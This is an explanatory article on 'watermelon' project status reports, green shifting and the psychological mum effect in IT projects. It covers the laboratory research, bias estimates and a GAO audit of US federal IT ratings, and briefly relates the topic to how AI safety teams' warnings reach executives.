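# Watermelon status reporting and the mum effect in troubled IT projects, and what they imply for AI safety teams

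## What are watermelon reporting and the mum effect?

A watermelon report is a status report that is green on the surface although the project underneath is red. The colours come from red-amber-green (RAG) status, which rates a project green if it is on track, amber if it is at risk and red if it is in serious trouble. People who run information technology (IT) projects use the term as a joke, but the problem it describes is expensive. Executives can learn that a project is failing long after the staff working on it knew. Since about 1999 researchers have explained part of that delay by the mum effect, which is people's tendency to be more reluctant to pass on news that is bad for the recipient than news that is good.

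The same question arises in companies that build AI models. Their safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards and report on both, but they depend on executives to act on what they find. If their warnings are softened before they reach executives, who may not know what the testers know, the company may release a model that those executives would otherwise have held back.

### Who reports, and what the colours mean

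*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) defines status reporting as any communication, spoken or written, about the state of a project's activities to people with an interest in it. It adds that reporters usually compare the project's spending, dates and working features with the budget, schedule and features in the original plan. Programmers and testers tell a project manager how their work is going. The project manager reports to a more senior manager or to the project's sponsor, the executive accountable for it. Above them is the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the organisation's technology and may have dozens of projects to watch. Teams often report weekly. Reports to higher levels tend to be less frequent, and in the US state whose projects Keil and colleagues studied, an oversight board rated each project once a month.

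Status colours exist because senior leaders can't read everything. *Watermelon Projects*, a 2014 article by a manager with twenty years in e-commerce, explains that these leaders look for quick indicators of where to spend their time, and that a red rating became an invitation for an executive to investigate. The British government still rates its largest projects by colour, as shown in the 2025–26 annual report of NISTA, its infrastructure and major-projects authority.

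The meaning of each colour varies more than the shared palette suggests. The software company Atlassian gives one set of meanings in a guide for teams, *Define your status markers*. A test manager at Microsoft gave another in a blog post, *There's No Room For Watermelons*, and the state oversight board had its own. (American writers mostly say yellow where British ones say amber.)

| Colour | Atlassian | Microsoft test manager | State board, in Keil and colleagues |
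|---|---|---|---|
| Green | On track | Everything on track | Routine |
| Amber or yellow | At risk | Some issues, but neither a green nor a red | Needs the agency's attention |
| Red | Off track | Concerns and issues with the project | Needs the board's attention |

Atlassian's colours show the project's condition, while the board's show who has to act. If a project is badly late but its manager sincerely believes the agency can rescue it without outside help, the manager could call it yellow under the board's wording but would have to call it red under Atlassian's. Two people can therefore disagree about a colour without either hiding anything, so Atlassian advises teams to agree in advance on when and why a status should change.

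### One project, three colours

The best-known story of inaccurate status reporting comes from Scott Ambler, a writer on software development, who told it in *The Green Shift Anti-Pattern*, in Dr. Dobb's Agile Newsletter in July 2006. A few years earlier, he had worked on a project in serious trouble. Every week he sent the project manager a blunt list of its problems, all of them outside the team's control. Several colleagues documented the same problems, but nothing happened. After a few weeks he ran into the CIO, who congratulated him on how well the project was going. She hadn't known about the problems until he told her.

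Ambler and his colleagues then looked into what had happened to their reports. The project manager had written in his summary that the team found the project challenging. His own manager changed the wording to the team enjoying the challenges it faced, and the CIO received that version. In Ambler's description, the team reported red, the project manager played it safe and reported yellow, and the manager above him, who was "more political yet", reported green.

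The project manager's sentence was true in a sense, since a project in serious trouble is challenging. The man one level above him added the invented part, the word "enjoyed". The status went from red to green in two steps, so neither man had to make the whole change himself.

Ambler calls this green shifting, the gradual softening of a status as it passes up through layers of management. It left the CIO with a watermelon report, but a single team can also produce one without those layers, as an example from the Microsoft manager shows. The team has a target for the share of its tests that run automatically, and it meets the target by not counting the tests that people must always run by hand. The percentage is correct for the tests that remain, so the box turns green and management has no reason to look further.

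Ambler's story is one man's recollection of an unnamed company, without the two managers' side of it. It shows how a status can change colour but not how often that happens. In 2006 Ambler described the team's problems as political, but in a later retelling, *Project Status Reports*, he called them only serious. Political trouble may well be harder to report to one's boss than a failing server, so the earlier wording could help explain why the managers softened the report.

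Reports may also change without anyone meaning to distort them. A blog post also called *The Green Shift Anti-Pattern* (2006), which discussed the newsletter a month later, compared the process to erosion, because every retelling changes a story a little and the sharp edges go first. On that view, retelling should sometimes turn trivial events into alarming ones too, as the post acknowledged. Erosion alone has trouble explaining why reports would mostly improve on the way up. If they do, somebody's motives are probably involved, so researchers need to measure the direction of the changes.

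### Where the phrases come from

Ambler heard the term "green shifting" in December 2005 at Javapolis, a programmers' conference in Belgium, from two people whose names he didn't get. He asked them in Dr. Dobb's to come forward. The term plays on red shift in astronomy, the lengthening of light waves from an object moving away.

"Watermelon" was a political insult long before it described project status reports. The Double-Tongued Dictionary's entry *watermelon* quotes a Canadian newspaper from June 1983 in which the Salvadoran far-right leader Roberto D'Aubuisson compares his Christian Democrat rivals, whose party colour was green, to a watermelon. In *watermelon*, a message to a mailing list for students of American dialect, O'Toole (2019) found the same joke about Belgian Greens in the Guardian in 1988 and pointed to traces from the 1950s that link the word to communism.

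It is unclear who first applied the term to projects. The earliest use that can be dated confidently is the Microsoft blog post, which had a reader's comment by 6 December 2010. Its author was already repeating a line she had heard, "Don't be green on the outside and red on the inside." According to an undated post by the cartoonist at Gapingvoid, the consultancy Thoughtworks had its own term, "Watermelon", for projects that look fine until they near their end, and commissioned the cartoonist to draw one. Marc Löffler's article *Watermelon Reporting* followed in August 2011 on DZone, a site for software developers. The Project Management Institute, the profession's main association, has since used the term too. Its page *Promise*, part of its guidance on agile methods, says that organisations with traditional methods have a lot of watermelon projects, but gives no count.

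"Watermelon" has a related but different meaning in IT support. A "watermelon SLA" is a service level agreement, a contract with measurable targets, whose targets the supplier meets while the customers are miserable. Rae (2020), in *Watertight not Watermelon Service Level Agreements*, blames agreements that are not fit for purpose. In such cases, everyone may have reported the numbers faithfully, but they were measuring the wrong things.

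### Four ways for bad news to go missing

Suppose a new payroll system cannot read the old system's records, but the executive in charge carries on as if nothing were wrong. This could have happened for several different reasons.

The project manager may report green in good faith, not knowing there is a problem because nobody has yet tried to load the records. This is status error, an honest mistake by the reporter about the state of the project. It is easy to make because judging a half-built system takes expertise and a good deal of guesswork.

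The manager may instead know about the records and leave them out of the report. Keil and colleagues call this withholding, the deliberate omission of relevant facts, figures or issues. A report can withhold the most important fact without containing a false sentence. If the manager mentions the records but describes them as a minor formatting matter, that is misstating (their word is misrepresentation), which means giving a false picture of the project's condition, or of the size or causes of its problems.

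Finally, the manager may have clearly reported red to an executive who did nothing. Researchers call a decision maker's failure to act on reported bad news the deaf effect. To an outsider, it can look as if the manager never reported the problem, especially after the project has collapsed and everyone is explaining what they knew.

The distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Better testing helps a manager who does not know about the records, but it does little for one who knows and is afraid to report it, and nothing for an executive who has read the report and ignored it.

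Withholding and misstating both produce reporting bias, a deliberate difference between the status a reporter perceives and the status they state. Optimistic biasing means reporting a status as better than the reporter believes it is, and pessimistic biasing means reporting it as worse. Status error and reporting bias together produce distortion, the total gap between true and reported status. Some researchers have tried to estimate the two parts separately.

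The mum effect is people's tendency to pass on good news more readily than bad, which gives them a motive to bias their reports. Someone who shares no news of either kind isn't showing the effect. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Unpleasant Messages", as Park (2007) recounts in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, a doctoral dissertation. The term refers to news that is bad for the recipient, but a red status is usually bad for the person reporting it too. A project manager's silence may therefore come from both the mum effect and self-protection, and researchers can't separate the two just by counting silent managers.

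Silence can also become habitual across a whole organisation when staff share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Park calls this belief a climate of silence, a concept taken from the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who argued in 2000 that it arises from managers' fear of negative feedback. New employees may then keep quiet even if they have had no bad experience themselves.

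### Why late news costs so much

Executives routinely approve the next round of spending when a project is reported green, but when it is reported red they must decide whether to send help, drop some features, change the contractor, or stop the project. False green reports postpone that decision while spending continues. This often leads to escalation of commitment, which means continuing to put resources into a failing course of action. Ambler described "walking dead" projects, which have no hope of success but go on for months, wasting money and wearing down the people on them, because nobody with the power to cancel them knows they are failing.

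The standard example in the literature is CONFIRM, a $125 million travel-reservation system that failed. Its executives said they had not heard its true status in time. Keil and colleagues write that the owners could have stopped or redirected the project sooner if senior executives had known its status and been willing to deal with it. People also escalate their commitment to failing projects when they have full information, so honest reports are necessary for stopping in time but do not guarantee it.

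It is unknown how much IT project failure comes from bad reporting. Keil and colleagues cite research by McKinsey and the University of Oxford, which found that large IT projects typically ran 45 percent over budget and delivered 56 percent less value than predicted. Park cites a 2005 KPMG survey of more than 600 organisations in 22 countries, in which 49 percent of respondents had seen at least one IT project fail in the past year. These figures show that failure is common and expensive, but they don't separate projects that failed because nobody reported the problems from projects that were too hard.

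### The research so far

Rosen and Tesser began with a laboratory experiment in which people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Other psychologists repeated the finding, and in 1975 Tesser and Rosen reviewed a body of research, none of it about software, in which the finding held across many settings, people and kinds of message.

Information-systems researchers began studying the mum effect in the late 1990s. In interviews that Mark Keil and Daniel Robey published in 1999 and 2001, even IT auditors, whose job is to find problems, were sometimes hesitant to report them. Starting in 2001, researchers ran a series of experiments in which participants read about a fictional troubled project and said whether they would report the bad news. Surveys of working managers followed. *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, 2009) surveyed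 561 project managers about how they reported to their executives.

By 2014 Keil and colleagues counted about fifteen studies of misreporting on IT projects. Keil or his co-author H. Jeff Smith had a hand in nearly all of the work they cite, and Keil supervised Park's dissertation. In the experiments, people said what they would do about a hypothetical project, and the surveys relied on managers' descriptions of their own candour. Nobody had yet studied how misreporting comes about while a project is still running, so Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people on nine live projects and in oversight roles.

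## Why do people hold back bad news?

A project manager who reports green on a failing project usually has a job and a reputation to protect. But people also hold back bad news when they have nothing to lose by passing it on. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed their 1970 experiment to show this by having participants carry news they had not caused to a stranger who had no power over them.

### The message for Glenn Lester

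The volunteers thought they had come to compare deodorants, according to *The MUM Effect*, a guide to the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab. Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) write in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* that while a volunteer was working, a second experimenter came in with a message for another participant, Glenn Lester, who had not yet arrived. Lester was to call home immediately because there was some very good news for him or, in other sessions, some very bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him. Shortly afterwards "Lester", who was working for the experimenters, walked in.

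In Rosen and Tesser's experiment, 35 of the 36 volunteers told Lester that there was a message for him. When the news was good, 82 percent also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26 percent told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Nine volunteers gave him the full good news as soon as he came in, while only two did so with the bad news. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups said they felt equally responsible for passing on the message and equally sure they had understood it, so confusion is unlikely to explain the difference.

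Almost everyone told Lester to phone home, but they left out the one word that would have worried him. They withheld information rather than misstating it. This was a mild case because Lester still knew he had something to find out, whereas a green report gives an executive no reason to ask.

Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tried a variation in 1972. A volunteer sat in a waiting room with two people who worked for the experimenters, one of whom was expecting news. After those two left, an experimenter gave the volunteer the message, and then one of the two came back. When the person the news concerned came back, every volunteer with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. When the other person came back, 85 percent of volunteers said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. People will talk freely about bad news as long as the listener isn't the one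 it hurts. This may be how everyone on a project team can know the project is red while the sponsor doesn't.

### Outside the laboratory

The evidence from ordinary life is thinner. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes a 1971 study by Tesser, Rosen and another colleague of an agency that gave financial aid to disabled people. They found that its workers took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award, but that may be because refusals take longer to write.

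O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Each card had a message that was either important or unimportant, and either welcome or unwelcome to its recipient. People returned more of the cards with welcome news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders would probably never meet the recipient, so embarrassment can't have had much to do with the difference. They may have wanted to avoid upsetting a stranger, or to please one.

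School principals also hesitate to deliver bad news, even though they have plenty of power over their teachers. In *Keeping mum in clinical supervision*, a research review for medical educators, Scarff, Bearman and colleagues describe a 2006 interview study in which over half the principals admitted that they had at first ignored or avoided the problem of an underperforming teacher. To avoid having to deal with the teacher, one principal had begged the students to behave.

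From a preliminary look at earlier studies, Dibble put the typical correlation between bad news and hesitation at .30 to .40, which psychologists call medium. This means that the average person with bad news to give hesitates more than roughly three quarters of people with good news do. Researchers have found the effect again many times with new designs, but nobody seems to have repeated the 1970 experiment exactly. There also seems to be no meta-analysis pooling the results of all the studies, although Dibble called for one in 2017. Scarff and colleagues reviewed work up to November 2017 without pooling the results. They found the effect in many countries and workplaces, but also some studies in which people gave bad news no later than good news. It is hard to know how many small experiments found no effect and were never published.

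### Whose feelings are people protecting?

In their 1975 review, Tesser and Rosen suggested several reasons for keeping quiet. People may feel guilty about bringing bad news, fear that the recipient will think badly of them, or not want to act sombre. They may also want to spare the recipient, assume that the recipient would rather not know, or be unsure whether it is their place to tell. Later researchers have mostly argued about whether people are protecting their own image or the recipient's feelings.

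Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested this in 1987 by having participants tell a test-taker that he or she had excelled at or failed what the participants believed was an intelligence test. Some participants thought the test-taker could see them, and others thought the test-taker could not. Those who reported a failure and thought they were visible took the longest, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Bond and Anderson reasoned that if people hesitated because they felt bad for the test-taker, they should have hesitated whether or not they thought they could be seen. They concluded that people display reluctance so as not to look callous.

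In *Straight Talk*, Sussman and Sproull (1999) had 117 people give good or bad news to a "student" who was in on the experiment. According to Scarff and colleagues, people softened bad news less by computer than by telephone or in person. If that holds at work, a written status report should be blunter than a conversation.

Dibble raised two objections to Bond and Anderson's conclusion. First, Bond and Anderson's participants were strangers to one another, and people may care more about a friend's feelings than a stranger's. Second, if two people can't see each other, the messenger is less likely to catch the other's distress, so being out of sight may weaken sympathy as well as the need to look good. The postcard results are also hard to reconcile with Bond and Anderson's conclusion, because nobody was watching the people who found the postcards.

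Dibble therefore compared friends with strangers, using 165 pairs of female students. One woman in each pair took a test of "social perception", and the other marked it and told her the result. Dibble had secretly swapped the answer sheet for one that scored either 30 or 85 percent. The markers took an average of 137 seconds to start speaking when the score was low and 100 seconds when it was high. When the score was low, they took about 14 seconds longer with strangers than with friends, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

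Part of the extra delay with low scores may have come from checking rather than reluctance. Dibble started the stopwatch when the marker received the answer sheet, and markers with a low score reported double-checking the answers much more often than markers with a high one. Eleven markers, all delivering low scores, told their partner that the test itself was unsound. People seem to check bad news more carefully than good news, which would give a project manager an honest reason to report late.

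More than a third of the markers who had a low score to report teased their partner about it, and nearly all of those were talking to a friend. It is hard to see teasing as a way to spare someone's feelings, and Dibble thought it fitted better with the idea that people worry about how the other person will see them, since they can predict how a close friend will take a joke. But he didn't think he had settled the question, because markers who scored higher on a measure of empathy also tended to wait a little longer before reporting the score.

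Nine years later, he leaned toward the other view. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that a very close friend needed 75 percent in a final exam to graduate on time. The friend was away when the marks came out, and the student happened to see the friend's score as the professor walked past, without anyone noticing. The friend then asked, in person, by text or by email, whether the student knew the result. The friend had passed in roughly half the versions and failed in the rest.

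Dibble dropped 51 students who misremembered how the friend had contacted them and analysed the other 309. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 when it was bad news and 2.27 when it was good. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email, although a need to look caring should be strongest face to face.

He then compared how well three fears predicted reluctance. Students who were one standard deviation more afraid of distressing the friend were .79 of a standard deviation more reluctant, with the other two fears held constant. The figure was only .12 for fear of being blamed, and fear of seeming insensitive had no reliable link with reluctance.

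The scenario favoured that result. The friend was a close one, and the student had played no part in the exam failure and so had little to be blamed for. The students were also only imagining how they would feel. Bond and Anderson had suspected that people who are asked why they kept quiet give the kinder reason, and a questionnaire cannot rule that out. Reluctance also does not always lead to silence. Whether the news was good or bad explained about half of the variation in how reluctant the students felt, but only about a tenth of the variation in how likely they said they were to share it.

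People probably hold back bad news both to spare the listener's feelings and to protect themselves, and which motive is stronger seems to depend on who is listening and what the messenger stands to lose. If staff are sparing their boss's feelings, the boss can help by asking for bad news. In another experiment by Conlee and Tesser, the recipient made it clear that they wanted to hear the news even if it was bad. More people then passed it on, but the mum effect did not disappear. If staff are protecting themselves, they will also want to know what happens to people who speak up.

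### Avoiding bad news or hurrying good news

An experiment that compares only good and bad news can't show whether people are slow to share bad news or quick to share good news. Dibble added a middle category in his dissertation experiment, which he later published with Timothy Levine as *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010). In each of 114 pairs of students, one took a test and the other entered the answers into a computer, which displayed a random score between 10 and 90 percent. A camera recorded how long the second student waited before speaking. This time, the delay did not include time spent marking the test.

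| Score | How good the messenger thought the news was (1–7) | Delay before speaking | Reluctance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–90 percent | 6.57 | 2.15 seconds | 1.75 |
| 37–63 percent | 4.94 | 2.79 seconds | 2.70 |
| 10–36 percent | 2.43 | 3.85 seconds | 4.48 |

Messengers were slowest with low scores and fastest with high ones, with middling scores in between. The middling scores weren't neutral, since the messengers saw them as slightly good news. But each extra point of bad news added about 0.4 seconds on either side of the middle, so there was no threshold at which the delay suddenly grew. Dibble concluded that the data favoured neither explanation.

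If people are also eager to share good news, reports could become more positive on their way up a company even if nobody is afraid. Each manager would only need to mention the good parts a little sooner, or more often, than the bad.

### When the listener cares about the thing judged

Glenn Lester's news surprised him, and he had no work at stake. But the executive who sponsored a project has often argued for it and defended its budget. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) studied what people say when they judge something their listener is invested in.

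DePaulo and Bell asked 94 students to look at 19 paintings, pick the two they liked most and the two they liked least, and write down what they liked and disliked about each. The students learned only afterwards that they would be discussing all four with an art student. She claimed that one of the paintings they liked and one they disliked were special to her, either as favourites or as her own work. The researchers told a third of the participants to be honest and another third to be polite, and gave the rest no instructions.

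When the participants liked a painting, they were just as honest whether or not it was special to her. When they disliked it, they rated their own honesty at 7.66 out of 9 if it was not special to her and 6.38 if it was. DePaulo and Bell's instruction to be honest reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The drop was half a point among participants told to be honest, nearly a full point among those given no instructions, and 2.4 points among those told to be polite.

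Some participants lied. More often they avoided saying whether they liked the painting, or mentioned many things they liked and played down what they disliked. DePaulo and Bell argue that people in this position look for statements they could defend if challenged. The Microsoft team that counted only the tests it could automate had found such a statement for its status report.

The art student would not have been completely deceived, because participants still sounded warmer about the special painting they liked than about the one they disliked. In a follow-up, 65 people read transcripts of some of the conversations and guessed how much the speaker liked each painting. When a painting was the art student's own, readers who knew that guessed 4.66 out of 9 on average, and readers who didn't know guessed 5.40. An executive who remembers that everyone knows how much they care about a project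 may be able to discount praise for it in the same way, but they still won't know what is wrong with the project.

### When the listener is the boss

A boss can retaliate against someone who brings bad news, whereas the art student had no power over the people who criticised her painting. In a written simulation that Scarff and colleagues describe, working adults were more likely to keep quiet with someone senior to them. Researchers now call this the hierarchical mum effect. Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues use the term in *Can we talk?* (2021) for employees hiding bad news from a supervisor or blurring the unpleasant details. They surveyed staff at a large healthcare organisation over three weeks and found less of it among employees who felt empowered and had a good relationship with their supervisor.

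In an earlier survey, from 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani asked more than 300 employees of a public utility how they handled information they passed upwards. According to The Decision Lab, those who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive reported less distortion, while those who were unsure of their role reported more. Both surveys relied on employees' own accounts, and neither can show the direction of cause and effect. Supervisors may also be more supportive of people who are candid with them.

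Many employees think their bosses would rather not hear bad news. *Bad News Gets Easier*, an article on surveys by the consultancy Sirota, reports that 35 percent of employees surveyed between 2001 and mid-2005 believed top management did not encourage people to report important bad news upwards. The figure was 37 percent for non-managers and 26 percent for managers. These numbers are two decades old, and they measure what employees believed about their bosses rather than whether they withheld bad news.

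A job can also make people more forthcoming, because it often comes with a duty to report. Tesser, Rosen and Batchelor found that people felt more obliged to pass on a piece of news when the researchers had made them responsible for doing so. In a 1979 experiment, Cynthia Fisher found that people acting as supervisors gave feedback faster to a subordinate who had done badly than to one who had done well, although the quality of the work did affect how much they distorted their ratings.

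Head and colleagues found something similar when they had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass on a vice president's budget decisions. They expected the students to avoid giving refusals in person by sending memos, but the students most often delivered them face to face. Head and colleagues attributed this partly to their instructions, which made clear that passing on the decisions was the students' job. But these managers were all speaking to subordinates, who had no say over their careers. A project manager has a similar duty to report to a sponsor, but also fears the consequences. On this evidence, the manager is likely to report bad news but may well understate it.

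None of the messengers in these laboratory studies had caused the bad news they delivered. In Dibble's exam scenario, the friend alone was responsible for failing, and fear of blame hardly mattered. A project manager who reports red may be reporting on a schedule they drew up or a contractor they chose, and the sponsor may have good reason to blame them. Fear of blame should therefore matter much more on a project, though the laboratory results can't show how much more. It can't be the only reason for silence, because some of the IT auditors Keil and Robey interviewed hesitated even though they were reporting on other people's work.

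## How often are project status reports biased, and in which direction?

Laboratory experiments can help explain why people hold back bad news, but they can't show how often project managers do it in their status reports. To count biased reports, a researcher would have to know each project's true state, what its manager believed that state was, and what the manager reported. The report is written down, but the manager's belief is private, and people may not agree on how bad a project was until after it has failed. Some researchers have therefore asked managers how they report, while government auditors have compared official ratings with their own.

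### Error and bias as two steps

*The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) treats status error and reporting bias as two successive steps, each with its own table of probabilities. The first table gives the chance that the manager perceives the project as green, amber or red, given its true colour. The second gives the chance that the manager reports each colour, given the colour perceived. Multiplying the tables gives the distortion, which is the chance of each reported colour for each true one.

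An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that managers judge their projects fairly well, but not perfectly:

| True status | Manager perceives green | Manager perceives amber | Manager perceives red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Amber | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Red | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Suppose also that they always report green when they perceive green, but often soften anything worse:

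| Perceived status | Manager reports green | Manager reports amber | Manager reports red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Amber | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Red | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A truly red project can end up with a green report in three ways. In 5 percent of cases the manager sincerely thinks the project is green. In 25 percent the manager mistakes it for amber, and 40 percent of those managers then report green, which adds 10 percent. In the remaining 70 percent the manager knows the project is red, and a tenth of those managers report green anyway, which adds 7 percent. The total is 22 percent. The same arithmetic for the other colours gives the distortion:

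| True status | Reported green | Reported amber | Reported red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Amber | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Red | 22% | 43% | 35% |

These managers recognise 70 percent of red projects but report only 35 percent of red projects as red. Most commonly, a red project is reported as green because the manager mistakes it for amber and then knowingly reports it as green. When the project collapses, that manager can honestly deny having known how bad it was, but can't honestly deny having made the report more favourable.

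An executive sees the report and has to guess the project's true status. How often a green report is wrong depends on how many projects are in trouble. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 500 are green, 300 amber and 200 red. The managers will send 661 green reports, of which 470 are right, 147 are about amber projects and 44 are about red ones. So about 29 percent of the green reports are wrong, and about 7 percent are about red projects. If the managers had reported what they perceived, those figures would have been about 13 percent and 2 percent.

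Of the 254 amber reports, 86, or about a third, are about projects that are actually red. An executive looking for hidden reds in this invented company would therefore do better to start with the ambers than with the greens.

*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) describes a model of this kind in which managers slant their reports only upwards. The gap between true and reported status could become very large, depending heavily on how much bias the managers applied. The article therefore concludes that the reliability of reports depends on an organisation's culture as well as its managers' skill. Because the amount of bias in a model is an assumption, researchers needed other evidence to learn how biased real reports are.

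### The 60 percent estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated that managers slant 60 percent of their reports on high-risk projects, and do so upwards twice as often as downwards. That would mean about 40 percent of reports make the project look better than the manager believes it is, about 20 percent make it look worse, and the other 40 percent match what the manager believes. The estimate came from a group of 56 project managers. According to Keil and colleagues, the work grew out of a simulation model that also drew on the opinions of a few risk experts.

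The estimate sounds firmer in some places than in others. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, Keil and his three co-authors wrote that they had "reviewed the records" of the 56 managers. They also left out the restriction to high-risk projects and described the bias as more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Readers could easily think the researchers had checked old reports against what had happened, but nobody did. In their academic paper of the same year, the four researchers called the exact frequency of misreporting unknown.

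The 60 percent figure is best read as an estimate by people who know the job. Managers may forget how often they biased a report, or be embarrassed to admit it, which would make the true figure higher. They may also call a report biased over wording that no executive would mind. The rate alone doesn't distinguish a manager who calls a two-week delay "manageable" from one who conceals that the system doesn't work. A sample of 56 managers is also too small to establish the rate for a whole industry.

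The figure is also probably too high for small, routine projects. Anandasivam and Premm describe a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new systems in government agencies. The respondents were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important or short of controls, as high-risk projects often are.

### Why would anyone report a project as worse than it is?

If the estimate is right, about a third of biased reports are too pessimistic. The mum effect can't explain those, since the manager is reporting more bad news than there is. When Snow and colleagues asked the managers in their study an open-ended question about why they biased reports, the managers gave reasons for both directions. The later survey of 561 project managers also covered both pessimistic and optimistic bias.

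Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told federal auditors that people running projects may overstate risk scores to get management's attention. Managers also have reason to exaggerate problems if they need more staff or want to be seen rescuing the project later. Some may want the help that a red status can bring more than they fear the blame.

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recommends some pessimism, on the grounds that pessimists give the most accurate reports because their outlook tends to offset their errors in judging the project. This can only work if those errors lean towards optimism and the pessimism isn't too strong.

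In the invented example, a pessimistic manager might make the same errors as before and report greens and reds faithfully, but call a project red 30 percent of the time when it looks amber. This manager would report about 78 percent of truly red projects as red, compared with 70 percent for a straightforward manager who reported what he or she perceived. But the pessimist would also report 31 percent of amber projects as red, compared with 10 percent. Across all 1,000 projects, the pessimist would give the right colour 75 percent of the time, the straightforward manager 80 percent and the optimistic manager 68 percent. With these numbers, pessimism makes reports less accurate than straightforward reporting does but catches more red projects. An executive might accept that if missing a red project is much worse than investigating an amber one, but may stop investigating if false alarms become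 too common.

### Checking official ratings from outside

Auditors can't see what a manager believed either, but they can compare a published rating with one of their own. The largest set of comparisons concerns the US government's IT Dashboard, a public website that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) launched in June 2009. By 2016 it covered more than 770 major IT investments, each consisting of one or more projects, at 26 agencies. Each agency's CIO uses a five-point scale to rate the risk that an investment will miss its goals. The website shows the two riskiest levels as red, the middle one as yellow and the two safest as green.

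In *IT Dashboard* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, independently rated 95 of these investments. The investments came from 15 agencies, and each was spending at least 80 percent of its budget on development. GAO compared its ratings with the official ones from April 2015, the month its audit began, so that the agencies would have little chance to change theirs in response to the audit.

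GAO started with each project's risk register, the agency's own list of things that might go wrong, with a probability and an impact for each. It combined the two into a score for each risk, counting a high risk three times as much as a moderate one and a very high risk nine times as much, and then averaged the scores. GAO rated a project green if its average was below the weight of a moderate risk, and red if it was at least the weight of a high one. It then downgraded nine projects because of cost and schedule overruns or serious problems in other documents.

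| Official rating | Investments | GAO rated green | GAO rated yellow | GAO rated red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 61 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Yellow | 22 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Red | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

GAO rated 60 investments as riskier than the agencies did, 13 as less risky, and 22 the same. The agencies were therefore more optimistic than GAO in more than four-fifths of the disagreements. GAO agreed with only 10 of the agencies' 61 green ratings.

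### How much of the gap is bias?

GAO attributed the differences between its ratings and the agencies' to the judgement involved in any rating of risk and to three faults in the agencies' procedures. It didn't accuse anyone of deliberately skewing the ratings. One fault was that the agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings that month. GAO's ratings matched 5 of those 40, compared with 17 of the 55 that were up to date. Another was that three agencies took more than a month to turn their data into a rating, so a new rating could be based on old information.

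Seven agencies did not consider active risks, such as a coming budget cut or the loss of key staff. Six of them checked whether each project followed risk management procedures, such as keeping its risk log current. A project could therefore score well even if its log was full of serious risks. The seventh, the Department of Health and Human Services, left risk out of its ratings.

None of these faults requires anyone to deliberately slant a report, so the agencies that had none of them are a useful comparison. The Department of Transportation, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration had 27 investments between them. GAO's rating matched the agency's for 10, was riskier for 15 and was less risky for 2. Better procedures seem to go with more agreement (37 percent, compared with 23 percent overall), but GAO still gave the riskier rating in most of the remaining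 disagreements. Eleven of those 15 cases were at Transportation, however, so these figures don't establish a general pattern.

The Defense Department updated its ratings only twice a year, so all 25 of its ratings in the sample were out of date. GAO calculated that using the department's next update, in June 2015, would have raised the number of matches from 4 to 10, leaving 15 that still didn't match.

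Some of the remaining gap may come from GAO's method. Nine downgrades and no upgrades can explain only a small part of it. The risk registers are a bigger concern because teams may inflate their scores to get attention, as the Homeland Security officials suggested, and GAO would then have turned that exaggeration into red ratings. Averaging the scores is also a problem, since a team can improve its average by adding ten trivial risks without making the project any safer.

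The CIOs may also have known things that weren't in the registers. The Department of Agriculture rated one project green although 21 of its 44 risks had high scores. Its officials said the project's funding was always uncertain and they had always managed. At the Treasury, 20 of the 26 risks on a payments project had high scores, and officials said the project was well run and had kept earlier risks from turning into problems. Both explanations could be true, but officials would probably say the same about a project that was about to run into trouble. GAO warned that playing down high scores like this often leads to overruns or failure.

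A more basic problem with the table is that the official ratings matched GAO's no more often than chance would predict. GAO gave a red rating to 38 percent of the investments that the agencies rated green and to 33 percent of those they rated red. The two ratings matched for 22 of the 95 investments, while shuffling the official colours at random would produce about 24 matches on average. If the CIOs had seen the same troubles as GAO and merely described them more kindly, the worst projects should still have come out worst on both scales. Either the CIOs or GAO, and perhaps both, were doing a poor job of telling troubled projects from healthy ones, so the comparison can't show how many of the official greens were dishonest.

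The GAO audit shows that offices within the same agency can describe a project very differently. Project teams' risk registers often listed many serious risks while the CIO's public rating was green. At Homeland Security, one team rated two risks as likely to occur and capable of making the investment fail. The department rated the project green, and when GAO asked about the two risks, officials questioned the team's scores. Ambler's CIO received a green report on a red project because of the same kind of gap. But the audit doesn't show whether Homeland Security officials understated the risks or corrected a team that had exaggerated them.

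### A milder audit, and other ways to lose a red

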